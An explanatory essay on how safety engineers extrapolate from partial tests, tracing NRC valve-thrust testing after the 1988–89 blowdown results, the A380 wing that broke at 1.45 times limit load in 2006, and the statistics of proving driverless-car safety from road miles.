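The NRC paid the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to check the formula under accident conditions. The laboratory studied valves that must shut if a pipe breaks outside the containment building of a boiling water reactor, in which steam goes straight from the reactor to the turbine. It tested two 6-inch gate valves in Alabama in 1988, then three 6-inch and three 10-inch gate valves in West Germany in 1989. In the most severe tests, called "blowdowns", the valve had to close against the rush of hot water or steam that a broken pipe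 would release.

The NRC (1990) published the closing thrusts for 18 blowdown tests and compared each with the formula's predictions at valve factors of 0.3 and 0.5. The table groups the results by make and size.

| Valve | Tests | Pressure difference (psi) | Thrust needed to close (lbf) | Valve factor implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch Anchor/Darling | 2 | 900–990 | 20,000 to over 23,000 | Above 0.5 |
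| 6-inch Velan | 7 | 600–1,300 | 9,000–16,000 | Above 0.5 in four tests, 0.3 to 0.5 in three |
| 6-inch Walworth | 3 | 920–1,300 | 9,000–15,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 10-inch Anchor/Darling | 1 | 750 | 29,000 | Above 0.5 |
| 10-inch Powell | 2 | 800–1,040 | 28,000–29,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 10-inch Velan | 3 | 990–1,400 | 33,000–40,000 | Above 0.5 |

The assumed factor of 0.3 was too low in all 18 tests, and 0.5 was too low in ten. The laboratory had sized the motors and set the switches to close every valve fully, whatever the formula predicted. Even so, the torque switch on the 6-inch Anchor/Darling valve tripped before the valve had shut.

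For some of these valves, the formula was probably sound in form and needed only a larger factor. The 6-inch Anchor/Darling valve and all three 10-inch valves were a harder problem because they suffered considerable internal damage as they closed. Fast flow can tilt a disc so that its edge digs into the metal around it, and the motor then has to make the disc cut metal as well as slide over it. The researchers called these valves "unpredictable", and the NRC concluded that nobody could accurately determine the thrust they needed without testing them, or a prototype, under accident conditions.

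The damaged valves had worked normally in gentler flow tests. An engineer who measured the thrust at low flow and scaled it up would have predicted the wrong thrust at high flow, even with clean data, as with the thin ruler that compresses in proportion to the load until it buckles. Tests that started with the valve partly closed also missed some of the damage, because in some blowdowns it began before the valve was half shut.

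The valve factor did not stay constant as pressure changed. The 6-inch Velan valve needed 9,000 lbf at 600 psi. Scaling that in proportion to pressure gives 19,500 lbf at 1,300 psi, but the valve needed only 16,000 lbf. The Walworth valve needed 9,000 lbf at 920 psi, which scales to about 12,700 lbf at 1,300 psi, but it needed 15,000 lbf. A part inside that valve bent during the blowdowns, which may explain the difference. These calculations are rough because the published thrusts appear to be rounded to the nearest thousand and the temperatures varied, but the Walworth valve's 18% error is large for such a short extrapolation.

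British and German researchers obtained similar results with gate valves of another design, according to the NRC's *Testing of Parallel Disc Gate Valves in Europe* (1990). In October 1990, before the general programme was due to finish, the agency acted on its own results. It gave owners of boiling water reactors 18 months, or until the end of their next refuelling if that was later, to correct any deficiencies in the kinds of isolation valve the laboratory had tested (NRC, 1990). It judged that the plants could keep running in the meantime.

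### Extrapolating from a partial-pressure test

Many plants could produce only part of the accident pressure at a given valve. The following example uses invented numbers.

A gate valve has a disc of 50 square inches and must close against 1,000 psi. The plant can supply only 400 psi. Engineers measure the thrust at that pressure, subtract the stem load and packing friction, and find that 8,000 lbf remains. The fluid presses on the disc with 50 × 400 = 20,000 lbf, so the valve factor is 8,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.4. If the factor stays the same, then at 1,000 psi the valve will need

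0.4 × 50 × 1,000 = 20,000 lbf

plus the stem load and packing friction at that pressure.

Suppose instead that the factor rises to 0.5 at the higher pressure. The valve then needs 25,000 lbf, and a motor set to deliver exactly the predicted thrust would stall or cut out 5,000 lbf short. Had the owner skipped the test and assumed 0.3, the prediction would have been 15,000 lbf, which is 5,000 too low if the true factor is 0.4 and 10,000 too low if it is 0.5. The partial test is worth having, but it protects the owner only against a wrong starting value, not against a change in the factor as the pressure rises.

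Extrapolation also magnifies measurement errors. An instrument that misreads the thrust by 800 lbf at 400 psi shifts the prediction at 1,000 psi by 2,000 lbf, because the pressure is two and a half times as high. The same error at 800 psi would shift it by only 1,000 lbf. This is a good reason to test as close to the operating load as the plant allows.

The thrust the motor can deliver must be extrapolated separately. The motor turns a nut on the threaded stem, and friction in the thread determines how much of the turning force becomes thrust. That friction can be higher when the valve closes against flow, so the torque switch trips at a lower thrust than in the no-pressure test. Engineers call this *load-sensitive behaviour*. A plant that measures 24,000 lbf of thrust with no pressure in the pipe may have less available in the accident.

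### Generic Letter 89-10

By 1989 the NRC's staff had concluded from the results of the first bulletin that safety-related valves would fail under accident conditions "much more often than had previously been estimated". They also had the first full-flow results. Generic Letter 89-10 extended the programme to all safety-related motor-operated valves, and to others in the same systems that someone could leave in the wrong position.

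For each valve, the NRC asked the owner to document the highest differential pressure the valve could face in normal running or in an accident, choose switch settings accordingly, and test it in place at that pressure or flow where practicable. Otherwise, the owner had to record the reason and describe the alternative. The best alternative was a full-load test of a comparable valve, at a plant or in a laboratory. Without one, the owner could set the switches by calculation and extrapolation from the best available data, as long as it later obtained proper test data. The staff called this the *two-stage approach*. Owners had five years or three refuelling outages to finish, whichever was later.

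The staff wrote that it was "not clear" whether tests at low or moderate pressure could be extrapolated directly, even with good instruments and plain liquid flow. Still, extrapolation was a better stopgap than the assumed factor of 0.3, and allowing it let owners correct known bad settings while they waited for data.

The staff left two conditions out of the plant tests. They did not recommend testing a valve against a simulated break in its own pipe. Later research by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that blowdowns can damage valves. The staff also did not expect tests at the low voltage that a weakened grid or generator might supply. Such tests could harm the valve or endanger the plant. Owners had to cover both conditions by analysis. The voltage calculation is simple because the torque of an alternating-current motor falls with the square of the voltage.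 At 80% of rated voltage, the motor delivers 64% of its rated torque.

Turning up the torque switch on every valve would not have been safe, because a higher setting makes the motor push harder when there is no pressure to resist it, which can overload the valve's parts. The setting therefore has to fall within a range. Take the invented valve again, and suppose the stem load and packing friction add 3,000 lbf, for a total of 23,000 lbf. The owner adds 10% for instrument error, 5% for variation in when the switch trips, 10% for load-sensitive behaviour and 5% for wear before the next test, which brings the minimum setting to about 29,900 lbf. If the weakest part of the valve can take only 28,000 lbf, no setting is safe, and the owner has to change the hardware or find better evidence that justifies smaller allowances.

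The NRC's *Information on Schedule and Grouping, and Staff Responses to Additional Public Questions* (1994) lists all four allowances among the criteria the agency had accepted, but does not prescribe their sizes. During inspections, NRC staff had found that some owners left out some of them.

### Objections from the industry

Plant owners had passed the required tests for years, and the NRC was now telling them that the tests were not enough. American rules restrict the agency's freedom to impose new demands on plants it has already licensed, a step it calls a *backfit*. In the NRC's *Results of the Public Workshops* (1990), written after three meetings with the industry, the staff conceded that the letter was a backfit and that they should have cited the relevant rule. They also conceded that they should have told owners to report "if" they would comply, rather than that they would. But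 the regulations already required the valves to work in an accident, and the staff still held that the old tests did not show that the valves would.

Some owners objected to the number of tests and said from the start that they would test only a sample. Others wanted to use risk analysis, which estimates how much each valve contributes to the chance of reactor core damage, to drop the less important valves from the programme. The NRC accepted risk analysis for deciding which valves to test first, but not as the sole ground for leaving any out, because it is poorly suited to faults that many valves share. The whole industry had been using the same optimistic formula, and a model that gives each valve a small, separate chance of failure badly understates the chance that several will fail together.

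Owners also asked how close to the full pressure a test had to come before they could extrapolate from it. The staff declined to name a percentage. They let owners justify their own method and pointed to one that the Idaho laboratory had developed, but did not require it. The full-flow tests had shown why no single percentage would be right for every valve. A test at 40% of the pressure might be enough for a valve with a steady factor. But if a valve begins to gouge itself at 80%, even a test at 70% would mislead. The staff were more willing to excuse a valve whose motor was much larger than needed, or one for which the pressure contributed little of the total load.

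The staff responded to the suggestion that the programme should cover only gate valves by saying that several plants had also found problems with butterfly valves, and that recent tests had shown high thrusts in some globe valves. Overall, owners had found more problems than the staff expected when writing the letter.

### Grouping similar valves

The NRC partly relented on the number of tests. In the 1994 supplement, the staff still recommended testing every valve where practicable, but explained how an owner could test some and apply the results to similar ones. The owner should test about 30% of each group, and at least two valves, at or near the accident conditions. It should also run every valve in the group with instruments attached, even if only without pressure. Valves belong in the same group if they share features such as maker, model, size, materials, flow conditions and behaviour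 in tests. Where possible, the owner should choose for the full tests the valves that are most important to safety and have the least margin.

Testing 30% of a group of valves can easily miss a problem. Suppose two valves in a group of ten need more thrust than their motors can deliver, and the owner picks three at random to test. The chance that all three are sound, and the owner misses the problem, is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. Choosing the valves with the least margin improves the odds if the owner's margin figures are accurate. Grouping therefore has to rest mainly on the claim that the valves are physically alike.

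In the full-flow tests, the 6-inch Anchor/Darling valve needed at least twice the thrust of the 6-inch Walworth valve at similar pressure, so a test of one valve doesn't reliably predict the thrust needed by another of the same size. Matching the manufacturer and model as well helps, but doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. The NRC's Generic Letter 96-05 (1996), which deals with repeat checks of these valves, reports that some of them had needed significantly less thrust in tests than "apparently identical" ones.

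As a partial safeguard, the staff required owners to examine every valve that might share a problem found in one valve, though a good result on one valve might not be enough to clear a similar one. The staff also ranked evidence by how closely it applied to the valve in question, with a test of that valve first, then tests at the same plant, then EPRI's tests, and last the industry's results in general.

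### From testing to prediction

EPRI meanwhile ran a larger test programme to produce a better formula. It confirmed the Idaho laboratory's main finding that gate valves usually need more thrust than their makers had predicted. Makers were also revising their figures. According to an NRC staff note from the autumn of 1993, Borg-Warner was recommending a valve factor of 0.45 after one of its valves showed high friction in EPRI's tests.

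EPRI used these tests to develop a calculation method for gate, globe and butterfly valves. An owner combines it with measurements from a test without pressure to get an upper limit on the thrust the valve will need against full flow. The NRC approved the method in March 1996, with conditions. Owners could then rely on someone else's full-scale tests of other valves, provided their own valves fell within the method's limits. The method still extrapolates, but researchers had checked its formula against the conditions that mattered, while the old formula had gone into general use without such a check.

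EPRI also found that the thrust needed to operate a gate valve can rise with repeated strokes until it reaches a plateau. A nearly new valve may therefore pass a full-pressure test when it needs less thrust than it will later. The NRC warned that owners might have based their confidence in some valves directly on full-pressure tests, without allowing for ageing.

In response, the agency issued Generic Letter 96-05, which asked every owner for a continuing programme to verify that the valves could still do their job. Owners had hoped to do this with tests that involved no pressure, but in 1994 the staff had said that nobody had yet justified it. A valve requires more thrust as it ages, and a test without pressure does not measure that requirement. It measures what the motor can deliver, which declines with age. By 1996 the staff would accept one approach, in which the owner ran the no-pressure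 test with instruments every five years or three refuellings, provided it had already established the thrust requirement under the earlier programme and added a specific margin for ageing. For longer intervals the staff endorsed an industry code with a maximum of ten years.

The agency had pressed for full-pressure tests for seven years, but it declined to call them the preferred method for repeat checks. A blowdown can damage the valve it is meant to check, and even milder tests may wear it. Once the requirement is known with some margin, repeating the hardest test could do more harm than good. The weak point of this approach is the margin for ageing, which still rested on limited data in 1996.

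### The Joint Owners Group and current inspections

Most plant owners agreed in 1996 to collect that data through a Joint Owners Group. Over five years, they tested valves of various types and uses at their own plants to see whether the friction rose with service. The results determined how often each covered valve needs testing, based on its importance to safety and its margin. Owners have to find their own way to show that the valves outside the programme, which the group calls Class D, will work.

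Periodic verification is now a legal requirement under NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.55a(b)(3)(ii). Owners must run the tests in the industry code and also maintain a programme that keeps the valves capable of performing their safety functions.

The agency completed a round of inspections of power-operated valves at the end of 2022, and Nuclear Engineering International summarised the findings. Some of the errors were of kinds already known in 1989. Owners did not always justify figures they took from outside sources, and some used a generic valve factor when the factor for their own valve was higher. Some lacked test data to support their assumptions about load-sensitive behaviour. Others had set a valve to shut tightly with no flow but had no valid test or analysis showing that it would also be leaktight after closing against flow.

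The inspectors also found owners misusing the group's data. The friction figures from the joint programme show how friction changes with service in the valves that the owners tested. They are not suitable for choosing a valve factor for some other valve, because the group tested a limited number of valves and its members analysed their results in different ways. Owners also did not always reconsider whether a valve still qualified for the programme after they had taken it apart, even though friction on new or reworked surfaces may start low again and then rise.

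Owners dealt with any immediate concerns, and the inspectors judged many of the problems minor because the valves in question had thrust to spare.

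## The Airbus A380 wing

Unlike nuclear plant owners, who often had no way to put the accident load on a valve, aircraft makers can bend a wing in a test hall further than any flight should bend it. In February 2006 the wing of the Airbus A380, the world's largest airliner, broke in such a test just short of the load it had to hold. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft ten months later, without a second full test.

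### Limit load and ultimate load

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, part of the European rules for large aircraft, defines *limit loads* as "the maximum loads to be expected in service", such as those from a violent gust or a sharp pull-up. In *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (2012), a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Bernd Sieker gives the limit for an airliner's upward manoeuvres with the flaps retracted as 2.5 g, at which the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

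*Ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5, so for that manoeuvre it is 3.75 g. Up to limit load, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent bending. At ultimate load it may bend permanently, but it must not fail for at least three seconds. Limit load is therefore the wing's operating load, and ultimate load is its required load.

The limit load is partly extrapolated. EASA generally expects the maker of a new type to check its load calculations by measuring loads in flight, but those flights need not go beyond about 80% of limit load. EASA does not ask for flight tests of gusts, because pilots can't choose a gust's speed. The 1.5 factor is meant partly to cover errors in these estimates.

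### The break in Toulouse

Airbus mounted a complete airframe in a rig in Toulouse and bent its wings upwards. The wings first held limit load. On 14 February, as engineers raised the load towards ultimate, both wings cracked at the same moment and at the same point, between the two engines, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). The wingtips were then 7.4 metres above their normal position. Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006) gives the load as 1.45 times limit load, so the shortfall was

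(1.5 − 1.45) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%

The test load was 45% above limit load, the highest load expected in operation. The rule requires at least 50% above, so the test load fell 3.3% short and a tenth of the required safety margin was missing.

Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said that a break within 3% of the target "shows the accuracy of the FEM", the company's finite element model, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the load on each by computer. His remarks were copied from the magazine Flight International by preiffer (2006), a member of an airline passengers' forum.

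According to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006), he also said that the calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" because Airbus had been cutting weight. The lack of margin explains the failure better than any flaw in the model does. If a designer aims for exactly 1.5 and the model is as likely to be slightly optimistic as slightly pessimistic, the wing has about an even chance of failing the test. With the same 3.3% error in the other direction, the wing would have passed at 1.55. Boeing's 777 wing broke at 1.54, which Sieker calls a near-perfect result, since a much stronger wing would have been needlessly heavy.

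### Proof by analysis

A manufacturer must show that the structure is strong enough in every critical loading condition. The European rule on proof of structure, CS 25.307, allows it to rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it must run tests to load levels "sufficient to verify structural behaviour" up to the required loads. The rule does not specify what level is sufficient.

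According to EASA's guidance on the rule, proof by testing alone is impractical in most cases, because there are many loading conditions and a test to ultimate load often leaves the specimen permanently bent. Engineers therefore calculate the strength for all the conditions, test a few and compare the results. For complex modern structures, EASA trusts finite element models only after full-scale tests have validated them, much as EPRI had to check its valve formula against full-flow tests.

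How much testing the manufacturer must do depends on how much the structure differs from earlier designs. The manufacturer normally tests a new structure to both limit and ultimate load. For a structure similar to an earlier design, previous tests and limited new ones may be enough. A close derivative may need no new tests.

The guidance also covers a specimen that fails below ultimate load. The manufacturer must find the cause by reviewing the specimen, the loads and the analysis, and may then have to correct the model, redesign the part or test again. Whether the manufacturer must test again depends on "the degree to which the failure is understood" and on how well the test can validate the analysis.

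The American rule was even less definite in 2006. The FAA "may require ultimate load tests" where tests to limit load may be inadequate, according to the FAA's *Strength and deformation* (2010). Practice had varied too. The FAA's *Interpretation of Failure for Static Structural Test Programs* (1986), guidance for small aircraft, describes a strict approach. When a part failed between limit and ultimate load, the maker repaired it, reran the test and made the repair part of the design. Some earlier certification programmes had been more lenient.

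The FAA adopted the European wording in 2014. One commenter objected that a manufacturer could test to 10% of limit load and still comply, and asked for a minimum test load equal to limit load. The agency replied in the Federal Register (2014) that the phrase "up to" describes the loads a manufacturer must verify, not the load for the test. The FAA normally requires a test to ultimate load, but may accept less if relevant earlier tests support the analysis. This answers the objection, but leaves "sufficient" to the regulator's judgement, as Criterion 17 did at Shoreham.

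The A380's certification began in 1998, so an older version of the European text may have governed it, though the difference is probably small. According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), the basic intent of the American requirement has not changed since the early 1940s. That document's advice on a failure below ultimate load is nearly the same as EASA's.

### Reinforcement without a second test

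To make its case, Airbus compared the test measurements with the model's predictions and used the break to correct the model. The test wings were the first set Airbus had built, and it had since changed the design for later aircraft, partly because those aircraft were heavier. According to an Airbus statement in the pilots' forum thread *A380 Wing Comes Off* (2006), the company would use "this calibration of the FEM" (finite element model) to prove the strength of the production wings.

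Garcia at first expected "essentially no modifications". In March, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told reporters that "the static test of the wing will not be redone", according to Flight International. He said there was enough evidence that the wing was good, and allowed for "minor local reinforcement somewhere".

By May Airbus had decided to reinforce the wing around the break by fixing metal strips on top of some of the stringers, the long stiffeners that run along the inside of the wing's skin. On aircraft already built, the strips weighed 16 kg and their bolts 14 kg, according to a magazine report copied into the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. On later wings, Airbus would machine the extra strength into the parts.

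Airbus could in principle have kept the same wing and lowered the operating load, as LILCO did with its generators. A wing that breaks at 1.45 times the old limit load has the full 1.5 factor if the limit load is cut to 96.7% of the old figure (1.45 ÷ 1.5). One poster in the 2006 thread suggested cutting the maximum take-off weight of existing aircraft by 3%. The A380 could take off at about 560 tonnes, so a 3.3% cut would have removed roughly 18 tonnes of fuel, passengers or cargo, whereas the strips added 30 kg.

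Airbus began fitting the strips before EASA had formally approved them. Phil Hamblin, who led wing engineering at Airbus UK, told Kingsley-Jones of Flight International that the agency had reviewed the company's findings and "has approved our approach". He expected formal approval later that year, with the certification documents.

EASA and the FAA certified the A380 on 12 December 2006. EASA's *Agency certifies world's largest airliner A380* states that the design complies with European safety standards and mentions a test evacuation of 853 passengers, but does not mention the wing. AIN (2007) reported that EASA's director, Patrick Goudou, said of the whole project that EASA and the FAA "sometimes had different opinions" before reaching a "common positive conclusion". The public account of EASA's view of the wing therefore comes mainly from Airbus. The outcome fits EASA's written guidance,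 which lets a manufacturer avoid a second test by explaining the first failure well enough.

### Was the analysis enough?

Some critics thought the reasoning was circular. One poster in the 2006 thread remarked sceptically that the rig had "proved" the model, with some error, so it was now acceptable to redesign the wing using the model. Another, in the thread *A380 Broken Wings* (2006), said that a certification authority should welcome the new computer models but still insist on breaking a new wing. It is fair to ask why the test is required if analysis can replace it.

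The reasoning is not entirely circular, because the test supplied information that the model lacked. Without the test, Airbus would have sold aircraft with wings about 3% weaker than it believed. It is harder to judge whether the corrected model was good enough to settle what the test did not.

There are good reasons to think so. The extrapolation from 1.45 to 1.5 was only 3.4%, far smaller than the step from a partial-pressure valve test to the accident pressure. Because the wing broke, the engineers also learned where its weakest point was and how much that point could bear, which they would not have learned from a test that stopped at 1.45 with the wing intact. Both wings cracked at the same place, which suggests a design weakness that a calculation could capture and makes a defective part in one wing less likely.

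But nobody broke the reinforced part in a full test. Strips make a stringer stiffer, so it draws load away from its neighbours, and bolt holes concentrate stress around their edges. Engineers understand both effects well, but here they relied on calculations to account for them.

The break also left any other weak points undetected. Because it ended the test, the rest of the wing had been shown to hold only 1.45 times limit load. If another part was also designed with no spare strength and the model overestimated its strength by 2%, that part would fail at 1.47. The test could not reveal this, and strips between the engines would not fix it. The best argument for a second test is that it would have shown whether such a part existed.

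The consequences of being wrong were small, though, because even a wing with a second weak point would hold almost one and a half times the worst load Airbus expected in service. This is a little less reassuring for the production aircraft, which were heavier than the design Airbus had tested and had different wings. Airbus needed the model to extrapolate from the tested design to the production one, as well as from 1.45 to 1.5 times that load.

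Service loads sometimes exceed the expected maximum. Aviation Week's *A380 Wing Test Worrisome* wrote that the shortfall "raised serious issues" and brought up American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001. The pilot's repeated rudder movements had loaded the tail fin of that Airbus A300 beyond its ultimate load, and the fin broke off. The A380 has some protection that the A300 lacked. Sieker expected its flight computers to work like those of other Airbus fly-by-wire models, which in their first two modes keep the pilot from exceeding the design limits on manoeuvres but cannot limit gusts.

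Still, the difference between a wing that breaks at 1.47 times limit load and one that breaks at 1.5 would matter only if a load fell within that very narrow range. EASA's decision looks reasonable, mainly because the gap was small and the wing had broken in a place engineers could examine. The A380's airline service since 2007 adds little evidence, because airliners rarely get close to limit load and even a wing that was 10% too weak would probably have a clean record.

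### The rib-foot cracks of 2012

In early 2012, airlines found cracks in the wing rib feet of A380s in service. These brackets join the wing's internal ribs to its skin. Some cracks started at the fastener holes. Others started at the edges of the foot's upright part, and EASA's *AD 2012-0013* (2012), a binding order to operators, called these more significant. EASA first ordered checks on 20 aircraft and then, on 8 February, on all 68 in the fleet, according to AIN's *EASA Mandates Wing Crack Checks for All Airbus A380s* (2012).

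FlightGlobal reported that Airbus traced the first type of crack to its choice of aluminium alloy combined with fasteners that fit very tightly in their holes. The second type came from assembly, when workers pulled the skins down onto ribs across gaps of 1.5 to 2 mm instead of about 0.5 mm. This left the rib feet under permanent stress, and normal flying then cracked them. Neither cause had much to do with ultimate load. Airbus's permanent repair added stiffeners, changed the alloy of some parts and replaced two ribs.

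A second static test would probably have missed all of this, because it applies a very large load a few times, and the rib feet cracked under ordinary loads over many flights. Manufacturers look for that kind of damage in a separate fatigue test, which puts an airframe through thousands of simulated flights. The A380's fatigue test revealed cracks in a different part, the front spar, according to EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1* (2012).

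The cracks bear indirectly on the 2006 argument. EASA warned that they could affect the wing's structural integrity, so they could have reduced the margin that Airbus had calculated. They also show that production wings differed from the drawings in ways that a model of the drawings would not include and a single test specimen might not include either.

### Other airliners

Airbus's next large airliner, the A350, passed its wing test. FlightGlobal reported that the wing withstood more than 1.5 times the highest expected load, with the tip bending by more than five metres.

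Boeing's 777X came closer than the A380 but also fell short. In September 2019 its fuselage burst just behind the wing at 1.48 times limit load, about 1% below the target. An FAA engineer told The Seattle Times (*Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, 2019) that Boeing could reinforce the weak area and prove by analysis that this covered the last 1%. The newspaper expected no retest. Boeing had lost the whole test airframe, and the damage was worse than it had first disclosed, but these facts mattered much less than how small the shortfall was.

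In a May 2009 test of the Boeing 787, layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wings join the body. This happened just above limit load, at about two-thirds of the required load. A model that is off by 3% can still be broadly credible, but Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing's models had not predicted this failure at all. Boeing reshaped the stringer ends and added fittings at 34 places. It tested the modified airframe to limit load in November, first flew the aircraft in December, and took the wings to 1.5 times limit load in March 2010.

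## Driverless cars

Airbus could learn a lot from breaking one wing, because a wing that holds 1.45 times the worst expected load will also hold any lighter load. Engineers can't test a driverless car's software this way, because passing one extreme test doesn't show that it will handle ordinary traffic. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from how far the cars have driven and what happened on the way. Road deaths are so rare per mile that no developer could drive far enough before launch to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Researchers first calculated how large this kind of shortfall in testing can be in work on aircraft software.

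### Software that must almost never fail

In the early 1990s the usual target for a critical system on an airliner was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that nobody could show that complex software met such a target.

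They considered an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the software and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

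Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten.

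Developers also fix the faults they find, so one could try to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more running can rule that out.

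Engineers could identify and increase the stress on Shoreham's crankshaft and the A380's wing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software usually has no such stress to increase, because it fails on particular, unforeseen combinations of events. More traffic or worse weather may make a failure more likely, but a car that handles a crowded junction in the rain may still misread an unusual trailer on an empty road.

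The aviation industry's software guidelines stated that no available method could estimate very small failure probabilities with enough confidence, and relied on good development practice instead. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants barred anyone from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also needed separate protection.

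### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the number of death-free miles that would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse is

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

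"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. At the same confidence level, that record put an upper bound on its death rate of about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

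The figure of 275 million holds only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also gave the formula for a record with deaths in it, and for the same claim at the same confidence it yields these distances:

| Deaths during the driving | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over five billion miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. Counts of this size typically vary by six or seven either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence, and the fleet has only an even chance of showing a gap that large. To raise that chance to 80%, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles,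 which would take a hundred cars roughly 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the same 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show how its injury rate compares with that of human drivers. With 3.9 million injury-free miles, it could show that its rate was no higher. With 161 million miles, it could show that its rate was 20% lower.

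In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Jones (2025) objected to the assumption of a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, Jones pointed out, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. That is correct, but a company with 100,000 driverless cars on the road has already launched them, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not finish this kind of test before release. In the same exchange, Strigini defended their calculation as a best case, since it assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

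The human benchmark is also debatable. Kalra and Paddock noted that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet that takes years to collect its miles may have to beat a lower rate by the time it finishes. The average also includes bad drivers, and alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those deaths to approximate a sober driver would lower the rate to about 0.64 and raise the required distance to about 470 million miles.

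### What engineering evidence can add

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers have run simulations, checked components and built in emergency systems. It seems wasteful to ignore this evidence when judging the car's safety from miles driven. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use it to form an initial degree of belief about the failure rate, then update that belief as more evidence comes in. But the full calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail.

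*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to defend much less. In its simplest form, the assessor states a confidence t that the failure rate is effectively zero, then assigns the remaining doubt, 1 − t, in the way least favourable to the car.

For a claim that the death rate is below b, the least favourable place is a rate of b itself, or a hair above it. If the rate were much higher than b, the car would probably have killed someone already, so clean miles dispose of that possibility quickly. If it were lower than b, the claim would be true. A car with a rate of b gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − b)^n, while a car with a rate of zero always does. Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence in the claim of at least

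t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n)

Take t = 0.9, b = 1.09 per 100 million and n = 100 million. Then (1 − b)^n is about 0.336, and the confidence is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.336) ≈ 96%

The miles alone give 1 − 0.336, or about 66%. This is the chance that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have at least one death during the test, so it measures how severe the test was. The 96% is a degree of belief that the car meets the standard.

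The assessor was 90% confident before the first mile, and the 100 million miles added only six percentage points, so the gain from engineering evidence is smaller than it looks. The table gives the minimum confidence for other starting levels.

| Starting confidence t | After 100 million clean miles | After 275 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% |

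Zhao and colleagues used a more careful version, in which the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. That assessor needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the hundredfold improvement needs 476 million, well over Kalra and Paddock's figure.

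The value of t has to come from evidence other than road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggested simulations and formal checks of the car's safety subsystems, which are simpler than the main driving software and may not use machine learning. One such subsystem might only bring the car to a safe stop. The assessor could also ask what fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows how such a calculation can fit into a safety case and concludes that high initial confidence could cut the required testing to a feasible distance.

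Critics doubt that anyone can justify such high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the history of software engineering is full of strong claims for development methods with little evidence behind them. They also calculated how much confidence a perfect record justifies. If a method has produced n very reliable systems out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next one to be very reliable too with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight that is 90%, and few methods have eight closely comparable successes. The assumption of near-perfection is especially weak for driverless cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts them with nuclear protection software, which may be free of faults. Driving software relies on imperfect machine learning, and its failures have killed people.

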